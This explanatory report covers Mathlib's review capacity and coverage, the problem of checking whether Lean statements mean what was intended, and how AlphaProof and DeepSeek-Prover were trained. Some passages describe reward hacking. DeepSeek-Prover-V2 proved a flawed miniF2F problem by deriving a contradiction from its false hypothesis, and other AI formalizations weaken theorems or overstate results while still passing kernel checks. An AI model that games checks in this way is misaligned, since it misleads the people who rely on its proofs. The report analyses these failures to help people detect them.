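Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, many of them waiting for their authors or for other changes. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, which covers the year from October 2025, put the number waiting for review at about 300, with a median wait of around two weeks. That wait is for one round of comments, and a new definition can need many rounds. The Initiative called the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth and aimed to answer 90% of submissions within a week by September 2026.

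Rothgang counted 28 maintainers in January 2025, 26 that autumn and 28 again in August 2026. These counts do not support Baanen and colleagues' statement that the number was growing steadily. The wider group of reviewers, which includes the maintainers, grew from 49 to 60 between January 2025 and August 2026. The number of theorems rose by 24% between autumn 2025 and August 2026 alone. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from past pull requests, tests whether language models could take over some of the reviewing.

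### Who pays

Most people who write and review Mathlib are volunteers or do it alongside another job. This began to change in 2025, when Alex Gerko, founder of the trading company XTX Markets, gave $5 million to Mathlib and $5 million to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The money for Mathlib created the Mathlib Initiative, as Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* announced. Oliver Nash, now a senior manager there, described it to other users as a group whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. It can hire reviewers, but the maintainers still decide what goes into Mathlib.

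The Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page has biographies of 28 maintainers. Five work at the Mathlib Initiative and three at the Lean FRO, and some of them also have university jobs. Two work for companies that build AI provers, Eric Wieser on Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team and Yury Kudryashov at Harmonic. Most of the others are at universities.

### Rules for AI-written code

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but they must disclose which tools they used and how, and they must understand and vouch for all the code they submit. They may not use AI to write their comments on GitHub or on the community's forum. A label marks pull requests that a language model generated. In August 2026, Rothgang said that further changes to these rules were under discussion.

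Mathlib's contributor guide says that as of March 2026, AI-written code failed to meet the library's standard "by a large margin", and that submitting it without learning Lean creates more work for the maintainers than it saves. That November, Taylor, who uses AI models to formalize his own research, wrote that the quality of their Lean code had risen dramatically over nine months. But he distinguishes a quick check of a theorem from Mathlib-level work, which involves finding the best way to state the theorem and making the code reusable.

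Reviewers object to AI-written contributions because of their effect on teaching as well as their quality. Many contributors learned to formalize mathematics from reviewers' comments, and according to the community's guidance, teaching newcomers can be far more valuable than the code they submit. Many reviewers therefore review only work by human authors. If a contributor merely passes the comments on to a chatbot, the reviewer has used scarce time without helping to train a future colleague.

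In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) made a broader case for patience in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. Six of the seven authors are Mathlib maintainers. They expect AI to contribute a great deal, but warn that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they favor discarding poor AI-generated code and redoing the work properly, with plenty of help from AI. They therefore object to poor design, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

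### Well-covered and thin fields

Taylor says that, beyond the undergraduate curriculum, Mathlib covers a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. Mathlib's coverage of these areas is uneven.

| Area | What Mathlib has or lacks |
|---|---|
| Algebra | Strong, with very general definitions |
| Algebraic geometry | Schemes over any commutative ring, but no cycle class map as of November 2026 |
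| Finite groups | Most of the sporadic simple groups still undefined in November 2026 |
| Complex analysis | Isabelle's archive had the strongest library in 2025 |
| Differential geometry | A more general definition of manifolds than any textbook's, but large gaps in the theory |
| Differential equations | Very few results when Zhang needed them in 2025 |
| Banach lattices | The core theory is in a separate library |

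Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is the source for the two gaps from November. The cycle class map is needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The sporadic groups are the 26 finite simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families, and mathematicians have known all of them for decades.

An apparent gap in Mathlib may also be deliberate. For example, it has no definition called "algebraic variety" because textbooks attach different conditions to the term. Users instead name a scheme and list the conditions they want.

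*Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a web page by the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, gives a rough comparison of Lean with other proof assistants. In September 2026, it listed 83 of its 100 well-known theorems as formalized in Lean, and 95 each in HOL Light and Isabelle. Wiedijk calls the list rather arbitrary, and most of its theorems are elementary, so it measures a proof assistant's breadth in older mathematics better than its readiness for research.

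### Why coverage follows people's interests

Mathlib's contributors choose which subjects to formalize, but someone else has to know each subject well enough to review the result. One question in the contributor guide is whether a new topic falls within the maintainers' own mathematical interests. If it doesn't, the guide's suggestion is a separate library that depends on Mathlib, such as the one for combinatorial game theory.

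The maintainers' biographies fit this explanation fairly well. Eight of the 28 mention work or training in number theory or algebraic geometry, and none mentions differential equations. But four maintainers trained in differential geometry or closely related subjects, and Mathlib still has large gaps in that field. An interested maintainer is evidently not enough, because each new result also needs its prerequisites in the library, at the level of generality that Mathlib requires.

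People disagree about how much Mathlib should include. Joseph Myers, a longtime contributor who calls himself a maximalist, would accept anything that others are likely to reuse, possibly spread over several coordinated repositories. In *Is Autoformalization needed?* (2024), Myers estimated that Mathlib would have to grow to 10 or 100 times its size to contain most of what current research depends on. He thought AI translation could help, but also suggested recruiting a hundred graduate students from different fields. If the number of theorems kept growing at the rate since autumn 2025, even a tenfold increase would take about nine years.

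AI developers would benefit from different priorities. A prover gains most from lemmas for the problems it is training on, whether or not anyone wants to write or maintain them. Mathlib's funders have AI in mind. Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement mentions datasets for future AI tools, and the Mathlib Initiative planned to build tools for extracting training data. But none of the Initiative's four first-year objectives is to fill in a particular field of mathematics. The money goes to faster review and better infrastructure, which help contributors in whatever field they choose.

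### Saving work and earning trust

Mathlib saves work for anyone who builds on it, because a proof can cite a theorem from the library instead of proving it again. Hales gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths.

Mathlib also gives people a reason to trust a theorem's statement. If every term in it comes from Mathlib, specialists have examined the definitions and other people have proved lemmas about them. This doesn't guarantee that the statement is correct, but it gives readers far more reason to trust it than the kernel's check does. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide how such libraries are built and maintained. The summit brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry at Harvard in October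 2026.

If a lemma is missing, an AI prover can try to prove it, and the kernel will check the proof as strictly as it would a human's. Missing definitions are harder to supply. As of November, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and a reader may have to work through thousands of lines to be sure what it means.

The AI company Axiom ran into the same problem on a larger scale when its system proved the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The kernel checks the proofs, so a reader can skip most of those lines, but about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Xena reported meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

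## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

No kernel can check whether definitions like those of the sporadic groups match their intended meaning, because it never receives the informal statement. People or AI models therefore have to read both statements to check statement fidelity, which is whether a formal statement means the same as its informal original.

### Zeros that change the meaning

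Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena gives an example of a statement that looks right and compiles. In slightly different notation, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ x y z : ℕ, x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's `ℕ`, another name for `Nat`, includes 0. A Lean version that lets x, y and z be any numbers in `ℕ` is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x and y to be positive would repair it.

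Lean accepts the definition because it only names a statement without claiming it is true. Any attempt to prove this statement would fail. A proof therefore protects against mistakes that make a statement false, but not those that make it easier to prove.

Lean's arithmetic can mislead readers in the same way. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so the library assigns values where a textbook would leave the result undefined, as Mathlib does for integrals of non-integrable functions. Dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0.

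| Statement | In ordinary mathematics | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / x = 0, for a real number x | No solution | x = 0 is a solution |
| n − 5 = 0, for a natural number n | Only n = 5 | Every n from 0 to 5 |
| a − b + b = a, for natural numbers | Always true | False when a is less than b |
| 1 / 4, with natural numbers | A quarter | 0, because the division rounds down |

These conventions can also make a correct statement harder to prove. One miniF2F problem gives the equation 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53 and asks for a proof that x is 3/4. A proof on paper would normally ignore the values −3, −4 and −11/3, each of which makes a denominator zero. In Lean the left side has a value even there (8/3, 3 and 2, respectively), so the proof has to rule out each case. Deming Xu raised the problem in the forum thread *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025) after failing to get DeepSeek's model to prove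 it. In the same thread, Joseph Myers described how he avoids such mismatches when he formalizes Olympiad problems. If a hypothesis contains a division, he adds the assumption that the denominator isn't zero, and if the conclusion contains one, he requires the solver to prove that the denominator isn't zero. He leaves these conditions out only when they are obvious.

Running more kernels does not show whether a formal statement says what was meant. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, and that 1 is prime under a definition that omits the requirement that a prime be at least 2. The Nanoda kernel correctly accepted both proofs, since both theorems are true under the definitions they use.

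### Four questions for an AI-generated repository

On 12 November 2026, Buzzard listed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem "was checked in Lean", especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Programs can do most of the checking for the last three, with comparator for the third and other kernels for the fourth. Even compiling the code can take more memory than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not make claims about the code until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

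*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site. Instances of an AI model write the site. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on an axiom that the site had left out. The first question exposed the most errors, with thirteen sentences on the site claiming more than the files proved. The AI agents that did the reading also listed twenty smaller discrepancies. In most of these, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the web page discussed the real object that the definition stood for.

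### How the reading grows when definitions are missing

Checking whether a formal statement says what was meant can take minutes or weeks, depending on what Mathlib already contains. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) concluded in *On mass-produced math* that this left little room for rigging.

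At one line a minute, a reader would finish the zeta statement in nine minutes. The 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would take about 93 hours. The 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture could take more than 160 hours, though perhaps less if some are proofs the reader can skip. A line a minute is optimistic for the definition of a sporadic group, because a single wrong symbol can make it define a different group.

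Since no one is known to have done this reading for the classification, Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a mistake in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, made it describe some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. However, the proof does not rule out a list that is too long, because an entry that accidentally covered groups that don't belong there would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

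AI systems make this kind of weakening error in fields that Mathlib barely covers. *Coding Agent Formalization of Numerical Analysis Reveals Flaws in Compilation-Based Quality Metrics* (2026) examines AI translations of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. Some code that the kernel accepted left out parts of a theorem or restricted its parameters to special cases.

### OpenAI's October release

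The zeta result was part of OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself. The corollary is in a folder of target statements for comparator, so a pass would show only that the corollary is true. theHigherGeometer (2026), replying to Buzzard on Mastodon, believed that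 the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis had the same gap.

OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. He had no reason to think the other theorems would fail his four tests, but many of them were still untested.

Published counts of the formalized results differ, even within Buzzard's post. The table also includes the figure from *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics.

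| Source | What it counts | Share | What the share implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 of 372 problems, or 303 of 722 papers |
| Quanta Magazine, 11 November | Results with a formal proof | About a third | About 124 problems, or 241 papers |
| Xena, 12 November | Papers with some Lean code | About 45% | About 325 papers |
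| Xena, 12 November | Theorems with Lean code | Not given | 290, which would be 40% of 722 papers |

OpenAI's later additions may explain some differences between counts made on different dates, but not the two figures in Buzzard's post. He may have counted papers in one place and theorems in the other. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, groups related papers into families and marks which families have Lean code. Its 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, so several papers can share one formalization. The choice of total hardly affects Buzzard's finding, since 38 is 13% of 290 and 12% of 325.

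The release also shows that Lean code is useful evidence. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

### What a wrong statement does to training

Training a prover takes far more statements than experts can read, and AI models translate many of them into Lean. If a statement is false, no valid proof exists, so every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing. If 5% of the statements in a training set were false, at least 5% of the attempts would be wasted, and more if the developer gave extra attempts to unsolved problems.

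A statement with contradictory hypotheses does more harm, because a model can earn the reward without doing the intended mathematics. This happened with `mathd_algebra_275`, a problem in miniF2F. In the original, y is the fourth root of 11, y^(3x − 3) is 1/5, and the task is to find y^(6x + 2). The solution squares the known value and multiplies by y⁸, which is 121:

y^(6x + 2) = (y^(3x − 3))² × y⁸ = 1/25 × 121 = 121/25

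The Lean version was:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  sorry
```

Lean treats the exponent `1 / 4` as a division of natural numbers, which gives 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis `h` reduces to 1 = 1/5. Any statement follows from this false hypothesis, so the single tactic `norm_num at h`, which simplifies arithmetic, completes the proof.

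Thomas Zhu found the mistake by looking at DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solution. The model had used `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`, and then derived a contradiction from `h`. Kimina-Prover did not solve the problem, and neither its team nor DeepSeek had noticed the mistake. Harmonic, another company that builds provers, had already fixed it in its own version of miniF2F.

miniF2F has 244 test problems, so one problem changes a score by only 0.4 percentage points. Zhu was more concerned that the model might have learned during training to look for faulty statements. A single proof can't establish that it did, since deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses is an ordinary technique. But training would encourage looking for faulty statements, because the group method strongly reinforces a rare success.

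ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with the same model, had more serious faults. Alex Meiburg, a forum user, found axiom declarations in roughly a third of it. One problem describes a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The Lean version states this as an axiom about every linear function of that type, including the function that is always 0, so it implies that 0 = 3. An acceptance script that permitted only Lean's standard axioms would reject a proof based on this contradiction, but also a legitimate proof that used the given value of T.

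Other statements in ProverBench have less obvious errors. One is about the derivative of eˣ at x = e but does not define e, so Lean treats e as an arbitrary real number, though the theorem is true for every real e. Another problem is false in the original English, so even a perfect translation would be unprovable. Rute was surprised by the errors because DeepSeek had described tests for false and contradictory statements in its first prover paper.

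A statement that is merely easier than intended does little harm in training, since the model still practises on a real theorem. It does more harm in a benchmark, and DeepSeek had to remove two PutnamBench problems from its score for this reason.

### Can an AI translate faithfully?

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that share this name. In the first, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and the AI uses a written proof to guide its search for a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to preserve the meaning of a whole text, including every definition and argument.

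Producing a Lean-accepted proof from a written one is no evidence that the written proof was right. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. It relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that stops as soon as Lean accepts its output can repair or replace the original argument.

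#### The Navier–Stokes proof

The main example Bastounis and colleagues give is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalization, and Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the two differ.

One difference is in an estimate for an equation whose solution depends on a function F. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. Each bound relies on an infinite series, whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the written proof and the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof, which requires one more derivative. The Lean estimate is weaker, but F has derivatives of every order, so the extra one is always available.

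The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains an extra term, and its derivation avoids a theorem that the written proof cites from the literature.

Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, and say mathematicians should therefore review that proof as carefully as any other. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean theorem is correct. Neither mismatch casts doubt on that theorem. The objection matters to people who want to learn the method or reuse an intermediate result. It doesn't affect training in which a model is rewarded for any valid proof of the right statement.

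#### The argument from undecidability

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve. For example, a textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if n exists. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A translation into Lean can hide this, because `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean would therefore set n to 0 and r to 1, and accept the proof.

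A faithful translator would have to know whether n exists. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no computer can solve in general. A machine that could solve the halting problem could test each n in turn, but if no n worked, its search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to arbitrarily hard questions, as measured by a standard ranking of problems that no computer can solve.

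The result is about a translator that must translate every text correctly, a standard human translators can't meet either. A cautious translator could decline to translate the remark, or add the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis. The added hypothesis changes the textbook's claim, but a reader can see it, whereas the 0 from `sInf` is easy to miss. The errors in miniF2F and ProverBench were ordinary slips, unrelated to undecidable problems, and Lean users noticed them soon after they looked.

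The paper's practical warning is stronger than its theoretical one. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models checking that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users who examined the result, could not find any accurate statements in one book, although Meta had reported 56% of its target statements as formalized.

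### What raises confidence in a statement

Expert reading is still the most direct check. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, warns that people must verify that the formal statements match the informal ones, even though the kernel has checked every file. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard keeps this work manageable by giving preference to problems that need little setup beyond Mathlib's existing definitions, perhaps a page. Reviewers check each new problem before it joins the benchmark.

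AI readers can help, as they did at Artificial Wasteland, but Meta's experience shows that developers shouldn't rely on them alone. The technology has improved quickly since then. Quanta Magazine reported in November that experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and with four large formalizations from Axiom. But satisfaction with a whole project is weaker evidence than a line-by-line check of its definitions.

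Some tests need no judgement about meaning. A developer can try small values, which would have exposed the misstated Fermat theorem immediately. A developer can also have a prover try to disprove the statement or derive `False` from its hypotheses, which would have caught `mathd_algebra_275`. For a new definition, proving basic lemmas of the kind Mathlib's reviewers ask for is a similar test.

A proof of the theorem shows that the formal statement isn't false, but the statement could still be too weak. Deriving known consequences from it helps test for that. For example, mathematicians have used the classification to show that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group. If an entry in Axiom's list were far too broad, this result would probably no longer follow. Deriving consequences can't expose a false statement, however, because a false statement implies everything, so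 even the misstated Fermat theorem implies the correct one.

Two people can also formalize the same concept independently and ask Lean to prove that their definitions agree. For the example from the start of the report, the theorem would be:

```lean
theorem isEven_iff (n : Nat) : IsEven n ↔ Even n
```

With the mistaken definition `a = 3 * b`, this theorem would be false. The comparison is less useful for two complete theorems that already have proofs, because any two true statements are equivalent in Lean's logic. A proof of their equivalence wouldn't show whether they mean the same thing. Even for definitions, the test works only if the two authors don't share a misunderstanding.

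## What AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover take from Lean and Mathlib

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof mostly on statements that an AI model had translated into Lean, and some of them did not match the original problems. These mistranslations did less harm than they could have, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. It could still learn from proving that a mistranslated statement was false.

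### How Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model combined with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. The main obstacle was a shortage of human-written Lean proofs. The company got around it in five stages:

1. It started with a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text.
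2. It trained this model on the proofs in Mathlib, so that the model learned which steps people usually take.
3. It used a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate about a million informal problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of formal problems at 80 million. That is about 80 for each original, so many must be different versions of the same problem.
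4. It had AlphaProof search for proofs and disproofs of these statements, and used each one that Lean accepted to train the model further.
5. For each competition problem, it had AlphaProof generate variations, practise on them, and return to the original.

The second stage uses Mathlib's proofs directly. *NanoProof* (2026) describes this kind of training data for a smaller open prover with a similar design. Each example contains a proof state, the tactic a person used there, and the number of tactics remaining. In the even-numbers proof, one example would pair the goal `IsEven (a + b)` with `refine ⟨w1 + w2, ?_⟩` and the number 2. NanoProof learned from 258,000 such examples from Mathlib, then practised on 96,967 AI-translated statements.

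In the fourth stage AlphaProof treats a proof as a game. A move is a tactic, and the system wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. AlphaZero decides which move to explore next by giving each one a score, which in its standard form is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of exploring the move so far, P is the probability the model assigns to the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. The search has tried one tactic 60 times (Q = 0.3, P = 0.2) and another 40 times (Q = 0.25, P = 0.5), so they score 0.33 and 0.37. A third tactic (P = 0.05) is still untried, so it scores 0.5 and the search tries it next. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and the results matter more than the model's first guess.

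The fifth stage adapts the model to a single problem using variations of it. For the even-numbers theorem, a variation might state that the sum of three even numbers is even, or that the sum of two multiples of 6 is even. According to the blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, Thomas Hubert of the AlphaProof team suggested in a talk that this stage was crucial.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved problem 4. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved problem 6. However, the contestants had nine hours in total, and the systems took up to three days on some problems.

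People wrote the six statements in Lean by hand. Four of the problems also asked for an answer (for example, "find all pairs (a, b)"), and AlphaProof needed that answer before it could prove anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers. These included the right answer to all four problems, according to Hubert and colleagues' *Nature* paper, as quoted in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025).

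Problem 2 shows what a successful proof involves. It asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a settles on one value g once n is large enough. The only pair is (1, 1). AlphaProof's proof resembles one of the official solutions, which works with K = ab + 1:

- K has no factor in common with a or b. Euler's theorem then gives a number m such that aᵐ and bᵐ both leave remainder 1 on division by K.
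- Choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of m. Then aⁿ × a leaves remainder 1, and so does −b × a, because ab is one less than K. It follows that K divides aⁿ + b. In the same way K divides bⁿ + a, so K divides g.
- Now choose a large n that is a multiple of m. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so K divides b + 1, and similarly a + 1. But ab + 1 is too large to divide b + 1 unless a is 1, and too large to divide a + 1 unless b is 1.

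Mathlib already contains Euler's theorem, so a Lean proof can cite it in one line, but AlphaProof had to find the idea of working with ab + 1. It found no such shortcut on problem 6. *alphaproof and the imo* describes its proof there as a long series of cases, unlike the human solutions, which first establish general properties of the function.

Both problems AlphaProof missed, 3 and 5, were in combinatorics. In problem 5, a snail has to cross a grid with hidden monsters, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. A strategy for the snail is easy to imagine, but in Lean it has to be a function that takes every earlier attempt and everything the snail has learned, and returns its next path. Writing the problem statement in Lean apparently took Google DeepMind's experts more than a day.

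This suggests that Lean and its library were a poor fit for the problem, but doesn't prove they caused the failure. The models that *alphaproof and the imo* tested in ordinary English also made no progress on problem 5, even when they had the right answer.

| | From people | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 1 million informal problems | About 80 million Lean statements |
| Proofs to learn from | Mathlib | The proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof found |
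| Tactics | All of them, as part of Lean and Mathlib | The choice of tactic at each step |
| Lemmas | Those in Mathlib | Intermediate claims inside a proof |
| Olympiad statements | All six, written by hand | Candidate answers and practice variations |
| Checks on statements | The experts' own care with the six problems | Disproofs of false translations |

Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that AlphaProof teaches itself "without human intervention". That is accurate for the fourth stage, where nobody grades the proofs. But in its own announcement, Google DeepMind listed nine people who contributed as Lean experts, including Oliver Nash, now at the Mathlib Initiative, and thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

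### How DeepSeek trained its provers

The first DeepSeek-Prover, from 2024, was trained on synthetic data. AI models translated informal problems into Lean and wrote proofs for them, and the proofs that Lean accepted became training data for the next model, a method called expert iteration. Version 1.5, from later that year, added reinforcement learning, with the reward based on whether Lean accepted the proof. In Kim and Yun's comparison, this added training raised its score on miniF2F from 47.5% to 48.8% with 64 attempts per problem. A tree search that used 3,200 attempts reached 55%.

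Version 2, from April 2025, gained far more by breaking problems into parts. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, was good at planning proofs but bad at finishing them in Lean. Ren and colleagues therefore had it write only an outline, in which each intermediate claim starts with `have` and ends with `sorry`. For the even-numbers theorem, an outline could look like this:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
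    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2
  have step1 : a + b = 2 * w1 + 2 * w2 := by sorry
  have step2 : 2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2) := by sorry
  exact ⟨w1 + w2, step1.trans step2⟩
```

A prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It could use `step1` as an extra hypothesis when proving `step2`. If it proved every step, DeepSeek had a complete proof of the original theorem.

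The steps also became separate training problems, with and without the earlier steps as hypotheses. A model that can't yet prove a theorem may be able to prove one of its steps and learn from that.

To begin training the large model, Ren and colleagues chose problems that the small prover could solve in parts but not as a whole. They joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's written plan. This gave them only a few hundred examples, each connecting informal reasoning with Lean code. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems that were hard but solvable for the model.

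During this training, the model often wrote a plan and then a proof that did not follow it. The team therefore added a consistency reward early in training, which penalized proofs that left out any of the planned `have` claims. This could penalize a valid proof that took a different route, but Ren and colleagues report that it improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

| | From people | From AI |
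|---|---|---|
| Training problems | The informal originals of many problems, and half of miniF2F | Lean translations, and the steps of DeepSeek-V3's outlines |
| Proofs to learn from | None in version 2's own fine-tuning data | Proofs from earlier rounds that Lean accepted, and DeepSeek-V3's plans |
| Tactics | All of them, as part of Lean and Mathlib | The choice of tactic at each step |
| Lemmas | Those in Mathlib | The intermediate claims |
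| Checks on statements | Corrections to miniF2F by the Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek teams | Tests for false and contradictory statements in version 1 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 therefore depended less directly on Mathlib's proofs than AlphaProof did. It still needed Mathlib's definitions, lemmas and tactics, and its base model's pretraining data may have included the library.

### DeepSeek's scores and what has passed them

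These are the large model's best results from April 2025:

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 32 | 82.4% |
| miniF2F, test half | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| ProofNet, test half | 1,024 | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 49 of 658, later corrected to 47 of 657 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 16 | 12 of 100 |
| Problems from AIME, an American school competition | 512 | 6 of 15 |

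The library also influenced the results in the last two rows. DeepSeek tried only 77 of CombiBench's problems, partly because some did not work with its version of Lean. It chose the 15 AIME problems after excluding geometry, combinatorics and counting problems, which can be awkward to state in Lean. DeepSeek-V3 solved 8 of the same 15 in ordinary language, but it only had to find the answer, while the prover was given the answer and had to prove it.

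Much smaller models have since done better. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 86.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, using a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 billion, reached 84.6%. On PutnamBench, Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 problems with 32 attempts each, about as many as DeepSeek solved with 1,024. Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 with 2,048 attempts each. General-purpose models have gone further, as OpenAI's result on the zeros of the zeta function shows.

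### How much of the proving the tactics do

Many of Lean's tactics search for proofs, so a prover can finish a step without working out the details. In the outline above, `omega` can prove both steps. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark for applied mathematics, describes `simp` and `linarith` among the common tactics. The table adds three other relevant tactics.

| Tactic | What it does | Example |
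|---|---|---|
| `simp` | Simplifies with a large database of rules | Proves x + 0 = x |
| `omega` | Proves linear facts about whole numbers | Proves a + b = 2(w1 + w2) when a = 2·w1 and b = 2·w2 |
| `linarith` | Proves linear inequalities | Proves b ≤ 6 when a ≤ 3 and b ≤ 2a |
| `nlinarith` | Also multiplies facts together before it tries `linarith` | Proves x² + y² ≥ 2xy, given (x − y)² as a hint |
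| `field_simp` | Clears denominators | Turns an equation with fractions into one without |

To prove b ≤ 6 in the third example, `linarith` assumes the opposite, 6 − b < 0, and looks for multiples of the known inequalities that cancel the variables when added to this assumption. Here it adds b − 2a ≤ 0 once and a − 3 ≤ 0 twice. The sum is 0 < 0, which is false, so b ≤ 6 holds. The model only writes `linarith`, and the tactic finds the multipliers and builds the proof term for the kernel.

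`simp` uses Mathlib lemmas that people have marked as useful for simplification, so each new lemma they mark makes the command stronger.

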